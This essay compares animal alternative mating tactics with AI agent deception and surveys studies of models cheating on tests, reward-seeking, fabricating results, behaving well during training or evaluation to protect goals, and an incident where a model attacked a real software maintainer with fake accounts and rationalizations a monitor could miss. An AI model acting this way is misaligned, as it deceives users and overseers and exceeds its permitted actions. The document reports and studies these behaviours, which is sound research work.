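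The idea that animals stay flexible when changing is easy fits most of the cases fairly well. Rove beetles change their posture, sticklebacks their colour, and midshipman guarders their behaviour at the nest. Horns and a sneaker's oversized testes take longer to build, and the males that have them generally keep them. The ruff satellite is harder to explain. Satellites in the German aviary didn't claim vacant ground, even though walking onto it would seem to take little effort. Perhaps their low testosterone makes it hard for them to defend ground, or perhaps selection has never favoured trying to claim it.

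When intermediate males reproduce poorly, selection can favour two distinct forms, whether those forms are inherited or conditional. Bluegill fit this pattern, since medium-sized cuckolders do worse than small sneakers or large satellites. Salmon fit it less well. Taborsky and Brockmann cite experiments in which larger parr did better than smaller ones, and in which size made little difference to sea-going males within the range tested. The swordtail *Xiphophorus nigrensis* has an inherited intermediate form that both courts and sneaks. None of this favours a genetically fixed tactic over a conditional one, because a gene and a growth threshold can both produce males of two sizes.

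Inheriting genes as a block helps fixed types more directly. A faeder with an independent's urge to fight, or an independent with a faeder's body, would probably do badly, and the ruff's inversion prevents most such mixtures. Dung beetles don't need a block because every male carries the genes for both forms and hormones coordinate which form develops. Some fixed types don't need one either. In the swordtail, variants of one gene change when males mature, which causes much of the difference in size and behaviour. Nobody has isolated the genetic cause in the isopod, so it could be a single gene or several close together.

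Shuster offers another reason why simple inheritance is rare. Drawing on work by Montgomery Slatkin, he argues that frequency-dependent selection favours additional genes that make the types' success more equal, so a tactic that began with one gene would quickly come under the influence of many. The ruff is evidence against this happening quickly. Its satellite version is probably about 70,000 years old and the inversion is older, yet the same block of chromosome still determines which kind of male develops.

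## What would make deception a lasting type or a fallback among AI agents

Deception among AI agents could be a lasting type or a fallback. A satellite ruff keeps his type for life, while a small rove beetle can stop imitating a female within minutes. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking many steps, such as running code or sending messages, on its own. It deceives when it serves its goal by causing a false belief in a user, an evaluator or another agent. An agent that exploits a faulty test without misleading anyone is cheating but not deceiving, like the hornless beetle that digs around a guarding male.

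### What corresponds to genes, status and fitness

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training) and its context (the text it is working from, including its instructions). Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the weights are the natural counterpart of genes.

| In animals | Among AI agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Model weights | Developers can edit them |
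| Circumstances | Instructions and the rest of the context | Developers and users write much of the context |
| Status | Ability relative to the task, the monitor or rival agents | One model can rank high on one task and low on the next |
| Fitness | Being reinforced in training, deployed or kept in service | The three can conflict |

Deception is a lasting type if it depends mainly on an agent's weights, so that some models deceive in most contexts and others hardly ever do. It is a fallback if the same weights produce honest work in most contexts and deception where honest work would fail. Some cases fall in between, such as an agent with standing instructions to close a sale at any cost, which might deceive customers for as long as it is in service while a copy with other instructions never does. This resembles a male beetle's horns, which depend on what he ate as a larva but last for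 life.

Fitness is the hardest part of the analogy to match, because AI systems go through selection at two levels. At the first, reinforcement learning, behaviours compete within one model. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds that scored well more likely. At the second, developers and customers choose which models to release, use and retire. A lie that earns a high score in training may get the whole model withdrawn if someone discovers it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who worry about AI systems seeking a high score on the current task should take several similar motives just as seriously.

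### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers choose and edit models, so training is closer to breeding than to natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) compares it with the breeding of silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Developers may likewise get traits they never asked for. Unlike Belyaev, they can also retrain a model to remove a trait, then replace every copy at once.

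Exact copying removes most of the variation that selection among animals needs. Two copies of a model can't differ in what they inherit, so differences must arise during training, which can happen easily. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026), Zhong trained one small model 60 times, letting it score its own answers. Every run began with the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order, yet the resulting models behaved differently. One claimed human-like feelings, and another praised its own drafts to raise its score. Zhong calls this a toy project, and developers don't normally let a model set its own rewards.

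Copies with the same weights and the same context can still behave differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random. For example, an agent might deceive in 20 of 100 identical runs. This would be a mixed strategy, of which Gross found no documented case in animals. Researchers could find one in an AI agent just by repeating a prompt.

Training may not preserve such mixtures for long. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, a common method in which the model gives a group of answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the grader accepts good answers more often than bad ones, the bad answers disappear, and the good answer that was likeliest at the start takes over. If the grader accepts bad answers more often, a bad one takes over. How common an answer is doesn't affect whether the grader accepts it, so nothing restores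 a balance, unlike in the example with one sneaker in five males. Outside training, a balance could form if developers chose to look harder for deception as it became more common.

A few model families also supply many of the agents in use. If three families each supplied a third of all agents, and an update made one of them deceptive, the share of deceptive agents would go from zero to a third as soon as the developer released the update. Another update could reverse the change just as fast, so the gradual rise and fall of types in an animal population is a poor guide to a market like this.

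A model may be able to plan around its training, which an animal can't do with natural selection. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that this model occasionally reasons, without prompting, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely later. In their examples, the model seems to believe that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers intended. A model with other goals could use the same reasoning and behave well during training to keep those goals from being changed. To an observer, its deception would look like a fallback, because it would be honest in one setting and deceptive in another, but the goals behind both would be fixed.

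### The argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks made the best-known argument that evolution will shape AI systems for the worse in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates it, argues that the conditions for natural selection apply to AI systems. These conditions are variation, inheritance and differences in success, and competing AI systems could have all three. Natural selection often favours selfish traits, which here means traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend harm. For example, a system that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable successors counts as selfish, because people lose some control over how AI works inside.

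The argument also applies to deception. If agents that hide their mistakes look more reliable than agents that admit them, customers will keep more of the first kind. But people choose which agents to keep, and they can reject traits they dislike. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* accepts that training agents on long tasks creates pressure to seek power, but suggests that developers can remove that tendency with other training, such as fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. This reply works only for traits that developers can detect, and deception is by its nature hard to detect, so the reply is weaker against deception than against most other selfish traits.

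Exact copying and the small number of model families also weaken the argument, because selection among finished models then has few variants to act on. They matter less for selection within training, where a model can produce thousands of different attempts.

Even if Hendrycks is right about the direction of selection, his argument doesn't settle whether deception would be a type or a fallback. Natural selection has produced both, the type in faeder ruffs and the fallback in rove beetles. Theories built for animals may also not fully fit AI agents. Vallier (2025), in *The Theory of Strategic Evolution*, notes that game theory usually takes the set of players as given, while evolutionary theory deals with replicators that don't choose strategically. He proposes a theory of agents that both pursue objectives and copy themselves.

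### Would weak or strong agents deceive?

Whether deception becomes a lasting type or a fallback depends on the payoffs, as it does with the fighting and sneaking males. In an invented example, an agent's ability at a task, *a*, ranges from 0 to 1. The payoff for honest work is 0.8*a*, and the payoff for deception is 1 if undetected and −0.5 if detected.

Suppose first that deception succeeds 40 per cent of the time, whatever the agent's ability. Its average payoff is then 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. Honest work yields 0.8*a*, so only agents with an ability below 0.125 do better by deceiving. If ability is spread evenly, the deceivers average 0.1 and the honest agents 0.45, so deception is a way for low-ability agents to make the best of a bad job.

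Now suppose that abler agents are better at deceiving, and succeed with probability 0.2 + 0.8*a*. Deception then pays

1 × (0.2 + 0.8*a*) − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8*a*) = 1.2*a* − 0.2

Deception earns an agent more than honest work, which earns 0.8*a*, when the agent's strength *a* is above 0.5. The stronger half of agents therefore deceive and earn 0.7 on average, while the weaker half work honestly and earn 0.2. The deceivers resemble the large yearling bluegill that become cuckolders. So when deception is a conditional strategy, the agents that deceive aren't necessarily the weak ones.

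The two cases also respond differently to attempts at prevention:

| Conditions | Who deceives if success is equally likely for all | Who deceives if success rises with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Detection costs 0.5 | Ability below 0.125 | Ability above 0.5 |
| Detection costs 1 | Nobody | Ability above 0.75 |
| Detection costs 0.5 and deception succeeds 20 percentage points less often | Nobody | Nobody |

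Doubling the penalty stops all the weak deceivers but only half of the strong ones. The strongest deceivers almost never get caught, so no penalty deters them. Better detection works against both groups, if it also catches the strongest agents.

Ability in the example is relative to the task, so the same model might have an ability of 0.9 when fixing a simple bug and 0.1 when asked for a proof it can't find. In the example's first case, the model would deceive only on the tasks it is worst at. If models improve faster than their tasks get harder, deception should become rarer in the first case and more common in the second.

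### Why deception could be a fallback

One model may write software for one user, answer medical questions for another and negotiate for a third. Its conditions vary far more than a beetle's, and it has plenty of information about them, such as whether it can do a task, whether anyone will check the result and what the instructions forbid. It can also switch tactics without a physical change, since the same weights can produce an honest report and a false one a minute later.

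Conditional strategies do well under these conditions. In the example based on Shuster's payoffs, if being flexible did not reduce a male's fitness, he would only have to judge his situation better than chance to do well.

Even a small penalty for switching between honesty and deception can remove the benefit of conditional deception if only weak agents gain by deceiving. In the first version of the ability example, a model that meets tasks across the whole range averages 0.400 if it is always honest and 0.406 if it deceives only when its ability is below 0.125. If telling the situations apart reduced the average by 0.01, the gain would disappear. In the second version, always being honest and always deceiving both average 0.40, while switching at an ability of 0.5 averages 0.45. The pressure towards conditional deception is therefore much stronger if ability helps an agent deceive.

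Training can produce conditional rules for choosing a strategy. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning can make a model settle on one strategy or use different strategies for different problems, drawing on those that appeared in its earlier training data. The finding is about strategies for solving reasoning problems, so it doesn't show that models switch to deception.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) suggests describing models in similar terms. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside the model that influences its actions, and particular contexts can activate it. Selection in training increases or reduces a pattern's influence. On this view, a model could contain one pattern that leads to honest reports and another that leads to false ones, just as every male dung beetle carries the genes for both forms.

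### How training could fix a disposition

A conditional rule needs training that rewards different behaviour in different contexts. Training can instead strengthen one tendency until it appears nearly everywhere, including in situations that training never covered.

Soubki and colleagues describe how a trait spreads with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait's average from one generation to the next. For a trait that anyone can judge from the written answer, such as flattery, it reduces to

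change in the average trait = Cov(ω, *s*)

where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are deceptive, and one training step makes each of them 1.25 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so the share rises to 25 per cent. The grader need not reward deception for this to happen. Deceptive answers only have to score well on average for some reason.

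Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts included a user's hint, and training rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test by the end of training. When a quarter or fewer were right, or there were no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end. Random guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time, so the model learned to follow hints only when they carried useful information. The equation's estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition.

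That close match is weak evidence that training resembles evolution in other ways, because the equation follows from arithmetic whenever training changes the probabilities of answers a model could already give. Following hints could also earn reward in this experiment, so it is a poor parallel to the foxes' floppy ears. The result does show that a grader who checks only for correct answers can still produce a model that defers to users when they are wrong.

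The equation explains changes after they have happened. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to predict them from the state of a model before reinforcement learning, checked against 318 training runs. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its frequency multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. A behaviour in 1 per cent of attempts with an advantage of 2 gains 0.02 units, while one in half of attempts with an advantage of 0.1 gains 0.05. In the report's tests, using both quantities predicted behaviour more accurately than using starting frequency alone. If deception spreads this way, it should spread very slowly at first in a model that almost never deceives, even where it would score well.

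### Why varied training may favour general habits

More varied training may favour bad habits that work on every task, though it should discourage tricks that work on only some. One such habit is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that. Reward-seeking is distinct from deception, but it leads to deception wherever the model predicts that the grader will reward it.

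An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, the AI gets 1,000 attempts at learning the best approach to each, but if they are spread over 1,000 kinds, it gets only ten. If skill at guessing what graders want carries over between tasks, the AI can practise it on all 10,000 attempts either way. In simulations, reward-seeking could come to dominate even when it was very rare at the start, as long as the training was varied enough. The model assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over at least as well as other skills. It also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker. *Physics of RL* calls this last assumption unrealistic.

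Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops this line of thought into a general framework. Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related effect, in which training can discourage a correct approach because it is less general than another.

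Biologists expect varied conditions to favour flexible tactics, at least when there are good cues to those conditions. These papers seem to suggest the opposite because they concern the general habit of reward-seeking, not the particular behaviours it produces. That habit can produce flexible behaviour, much as the single rule "fight when large, otherwise sneak" produces two tactics.

### A fixed rule that produces conditional lies

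*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether such a habit grows during training. A model that follows its grader's preferences looks identical to one that follows its developer's as long as those preferences match, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and the developer.

They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A capable model might have disbelieved the claims or recognised a test if they had been put in a prompt, which would have been simpler.

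Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Another 14 coding tests used harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In those tests, the models also became more likely to side with the grader, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

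The late version has a conditional strategy by the tests biologists use. Copies that started with the same weights lied either most of the time or rarely, depending on what they had come to believe about the grader. Acquiring those beliefs changed their weights, so the comparison with brothers raised on different food is inexact, but the change concerned what others reward, not how the model should act. Training seems to have strengthened the rule that links beliefs about rewards to behavior. Every copy of the late version would carry that rule, but the model would appear honest to someone who tested it only where graders reward honesty.

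The rule may not apply to every situation or every model. Højmark and colleagues measured it only in coding tasks, which o3's training covered heavily, and they treat reward-seeking as specific to a given range of situations. A model could do what graders want when writing code and what users want in conversation. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. One failed replication on a different model can't show which difference in training was responsible.

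Training a model on a narrow undesirable behaviour can lead it to misbehave in ways that were not part of the training. Soubki and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues that found this, and another from that year in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar spread in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their grading. Højmark and colleagues later measured what may be spreading by comparing the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. When they switched what the grader supposedly preferred, the original model's behaviour shifted toward that preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86.

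This is the best evidence here for a lasting type, because the two versions face the same situations and differ only in their training. But their behavior again differs in how closely they follow the grader, which could make either version honest or deceptive. They are more like two beetles with different thresholds than like a faeder and an independent ruff.

Retraining may not remove the rule once a model has it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that predicts well what the grader will reward will score as well as a model that shares its developers' aims, so training favours neither. If developers catch the reward-seeker lying and penalise it, it may learn only that graders penalise lying in that situation.

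## What experiments show about when AI agents deceive

Researchers can give one AI model the same task in two situations and compare how often it deceives, much as biologists raise brothers on different food.

Early experiments mostly showed that AI agents could deceive. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues put GPT-4 under pressure in a simulated trading job, where it used an insider tip and hid this from its manager. Later studies cover more models and situations, but many measure cheating rather than deception.

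### Cheating and deception

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which AI models played chess against the engine Stockfish. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek R1, which are reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in text before answering), cheated by editing the game's files in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed. The hint changed these two models' behaviour without changing their weights, although they may have taken it as permission. Editing the files did not by itself give anyone a false belief.

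In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where an unwanted action would score well. In one, a model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a model whose program passed them all had cheated. In another, one of the model's tasks was described in an empty file, and some models submitted an invented answer without mentioning that the file was empty. This is deceptive because a reader would believe the model had done the task. Since the first setting measures cheating rather than deception, an average over all eight is not a rate of deception.

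An agent can also deceive using only true statements. In *Trilemma* (2026), pairs of agents had to agree on who would do which task, and 135 of the agents were pursuing one particular assignment. Of these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misdirected their partner without making a specific false claim, for example by presenting a person's lack of preparation as a chance to learn. The paper describes these 66 as technically honest. If deception means causing a false belief, those whose misdirection worked should also count as deceivers, which would raise the share from 30 per cent to as much as 79 per cent.

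### The same model with and without a reason to deceive

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the widest range of situations. It uses 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version containing routine requirements and a second version that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unchecked, or a conflict between goals. In one pressure task, an editor warned that a missed deadline would mean failure and possible replacement. The facts and tools were the same in both versions, and the model had the information it needed to report honestly, so ignorance doesn't explain a false report. A separate model judged whether each run was deceptive, and agreed with human judges on 97 per cent of a sample of 100.

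The table gives the percentage of deceptive runs in the neutral version, then in the version with an added inducement.

| Model | Reporting on tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
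| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

The rate rose in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 42 percentage points for tool use, 28 for coding and 56 for long tasks. Each model had the same weights in both versions, so this is strong evidence that deception is conditional. Grok 4.5 was among the most honest models on neutral long tasks and became the most deceptive once researchers added an inducement. The coding figures are the least clear measure of deception, because that part of the benchmark also tracks whether models exploit tests.

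Some of the inducements come close to asking for deception. In one task, an agent assesses a claim while its department requires it to keep the original conclusion and not reopen the review. An agent that complies may mislead readers because of its instructions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues more generally that a model's ability to deceive for a goal supplied by its context doesn't show that the goal arose in the model. An agent that deceives when its instructions favour deception is still following a conditional rule, but that wouldn't make deception a fallback.

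Agents also make more false announcements when they have permission to lie. In the game studied in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents shared resources, could attack one another and announced what they would do next turn. Their announcements proved false 44 per cent of the time without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it. Most of the increase came from agents naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17 to 34 per cent. The 44 per cent figure probably overstates deception, because an agent that announces an attack and then doesn't attack may have changed its plan.

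### Tasks that an honest agent cannot finish

If deception is a fallback, agents should deceive more when honest work can't succeed. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks by changing the tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so passing the tests required cheating.

On one set of realistic software repairs, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time and o3 49 per cent. When the researchers gave the models a way to stop and ask for human help, these rates fell to 9 and 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 therefore seems to have been a way to finish when they had no acceptable way to give up.

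The wording of the request mattered even more on a set of shorter problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of them under the loosest prompt, but on only 1 per cent when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The loosest prompt asked models to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but they could not do both. Models that cheated disobeyed the first instruction to satisfy the second, so the 92 per cent partly measures which instruction GPT-5 put first.

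This design has no comparison group of tasks that models can solve honestly. On an ordinary task, a program that passes the tests may be correct, so researchers can't count cheats in the same way. They found that models cheated slightly more when they could resubmit after failing, 38 per cent on average against 33. That fits the idea that cheating is a fallback, but extra attempts also give a model more chances to cheat successfully. The cheating rate also depends on more than whether a task is impossible. When the researchers changed a single expected answer in the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the software repairs but 2.9 per cent of the shorter problems.

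The same remedy reduced deception in the setting with the empty file, where Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they couldn't solve. Invented answers fell to below 3 per cent for every model except Grok 4, which still gave them 7 per cent of the time. This option made honesty more rewarding without changing the penalty for deception or the chance of detection. Results were mixed in the programming settings, where several models cheated as often as before or slightly more.

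*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes what can happen when an agent has no such option. One agent noted in its log that it had found no dose for a drug, then reported a specific number with a plausible explanation. Similar cases occurred in finance and public policy, and in models from different families. They show that the agents had registered their failure before they hid it. But the researchers picked ten representative cases, so we can't tell from them how common this is.

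### Competition for customers and votes

In the animal cases, a male's best tactic often depends on his rivals. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Deception increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

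These appear to be relative increases, so they give little indication of how common deception was. If 10 per cent of sales messages were deceptive at the start, a 14 per cent increase would bring the share to 11.4 per cent. The study also changes the models by optimising them, so it resembles a breeding experiment more than a change in one beetle's food. It suggests that selection for success with an audience can favour deception, but does not show whether the resulting models would deceive in every setting or only when selling something.

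*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without changing their weights. The models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each model had a private profile of its abilities and costs, and a client chose a winner based on what the bidders told it. Even without permission to deceive, the models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of single-round contests. The agents then reviewed a contest and rewrote their own instructions. Where the rules allowed deception, Qwen3-Max won 12 per cent of its bids before this revision and 56 per cent after it, and it also made more false claims after the revision.

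An agent can therefore learn within its context that deception works. But the agents deceived so often from the start that the experiment provides little evidence about what makes an honest agent begin to deceive. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor who identified false claims, so the results may partly reflect what persuades GPT-4o.

### Do some models deceive more everywhere?

If deception were a fixed trait, models should rank in roughly the same order on different kinds of task. We can test this by ranking the nine models in Xu and colleagues' results by how often they deceived with an inducement in each kind of task, then correlating the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and one of about 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation is 0.67 between tool use and long tasks, −0.13 between tool use and coding, and −0.30 between coding and long tasks. A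 model that often misreports its use of tools therefore tends to deceive in long tasks as well, but neither predicts its rank in coding. With only nine models, all three correlations are rough.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 deceived the most in coding and less than most models in the other two kinds of task. Their rates differ by no more than about five percentage points in any of the six columns of results. They probably share much of their training. They have in common a pattern of responses to circumstances rather than a general level of deceit, much as related beetles can share a threshold for growing horns. The two DeepSeek models are less alike, and their rates differ by 29 points on neutral long tasks.

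Results from other benchmarks differ on which model families are honest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the most gaming in Grok 4 and the least in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test on software tasks without added pressure, Claude Opus 4.8 was deceptive in about 3 per cent of responses to one type of task and in none to the other. But the later Claude models had the highest coding rates in Xu and colleagues' results. The studies used different model versions and definitions, so these results don't contradict each other, but they give little support to the idea that a whole family is honest or dishonest.

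*SWE-DeceptionBench* tests "active" and "passive" deception separately. GPT-5.5 scored 2.5 per cent on the active tasks and 44 per cent on the passive ones, so using only one set would have made it look either honest or badly deceptive.

Repeated games are another way to look for lasting differences. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), by Payne and Alloui-Cros, applies evolutionary game theory to models playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A model that defects more than others across many opponents could be called an uncooperative type. But defection is deceptive only if the model has led its partner to expect cooperation.

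Training shifts a model's general tendency to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained version gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent elsewhere. Much of the training was in mathematics and coding, so the habit seems to have extended to other kinds of task while remaining strongest in those close to the training. Some of the increase may be due to ability, because the untrained versions struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

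### Are the deceivers weak?

Less able models may deceive more because they fail more, or they may give more wrong answers that look like deception. Researchers can tell which is happening by checking what a model had recognised before it answered. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, mistakes and inability accounted for only 2 per cent of responses to the active deception tasks. Most of the deception there came from models that noticed a problem but did not report it properly.

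*LH-Deception* (2025) provides the most direct support for the idea that weakness leads to deception. Models worked through long series of tasks for a supervisor, and those that needed more rounds deceived more often (a correlation of 0.72). Gemini 2.5 Pro usually succeeded at the first attempt and had a fairly low deception rate. The researchers interpret long interactions as a sign of weaker ability. But longer interactions also give a model more opportunities to deceive, which could explain some of the correlation even if the models were equally able.

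Xu and colleagues' results include a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and deception did not consistently rise or fall with ability. With an inducement, Claude Haiku 4.5 deceived more than Opus 5 in tool use (67 against 36 per cent) and long tasks (97 against 83), but much less in coding (28 against 64). GPT-5.6 Terra and the apparently more capable Sol show the same pattern, while the larger DeepSeek model deceived less than the smaller one only in coding. Haiku 4.5 also belongs to an older generation than Opus 5, so the two differ in more than ability.

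Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible software repairs, though the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Impossible tasks remove the main reason to expect honesty from strong models, which is that they can do the work. No model can complete these tasks without cheating, but a strong model is better than a weak one at finding a way to cheat.

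Skill at deception grows with ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game called Hoodwinked, in which agents playing killers tried to escape detection. Killers run by GPT-4 succeeded more often than those run by smaller models. The game requires killers to deceive, so it measures how well a model deceives, not how readily it chooses to. In the earlier ability example, strong agents gain most from deceiving when skill at deception grows with ability.

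### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could solve hacking challenges, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went outside its assigned target. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This was deception as well as cheating, because the accounts made one agent look like several people. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that nobody was harmed.

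Mythos 5 took actions beyond its assignment in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It had internet access, and the tests ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 such actions in ten of 122 runs across all the models tested, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 43 runs are part of the 122, Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment in 21 per cent of its runs and the other models in about 1 per cent of theirs. That is a large difference between models, although Mythos 5 stayed within its assignment in its other 34 runs.

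Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. To the summary that Mythos 5 used to keep track of its work, they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds, but when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a further section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

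Mythos 5 gave one answer when questioned and did something else when working. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had said that doing so would harm real people. Asking a model about its conduct is therefore a poor test of its type. But the explicit prohibition had a large effect, so the tendency to attack was not completely fixed.

Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated, for reasons the researchers considered clearly invalid. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. The invalid arguments always supported continuing the task. It isn't clear whether the model was using them to deceive anyone, but a monitor that accepted the reasoning would have missed the attack.

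The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
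| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be impractical, so it might attack where the obstacles were lower. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why attacks became more common from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to its successors. Here the weak agents look honest, which is the reverse of "the best of a bad job".

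The low rates of the newer Claude models are harder to interpret. These models suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer models may have better dispositions, or they may hold back when they think they are being checked. If they are holding back, their good behaviour is conditional, and their attack rate in ordinary use could be higher than the rate in the table. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and an agent that thinks its target doesn't exist may not be trying to mislead anyone.

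### Why 700 agents joined an attack and others did not

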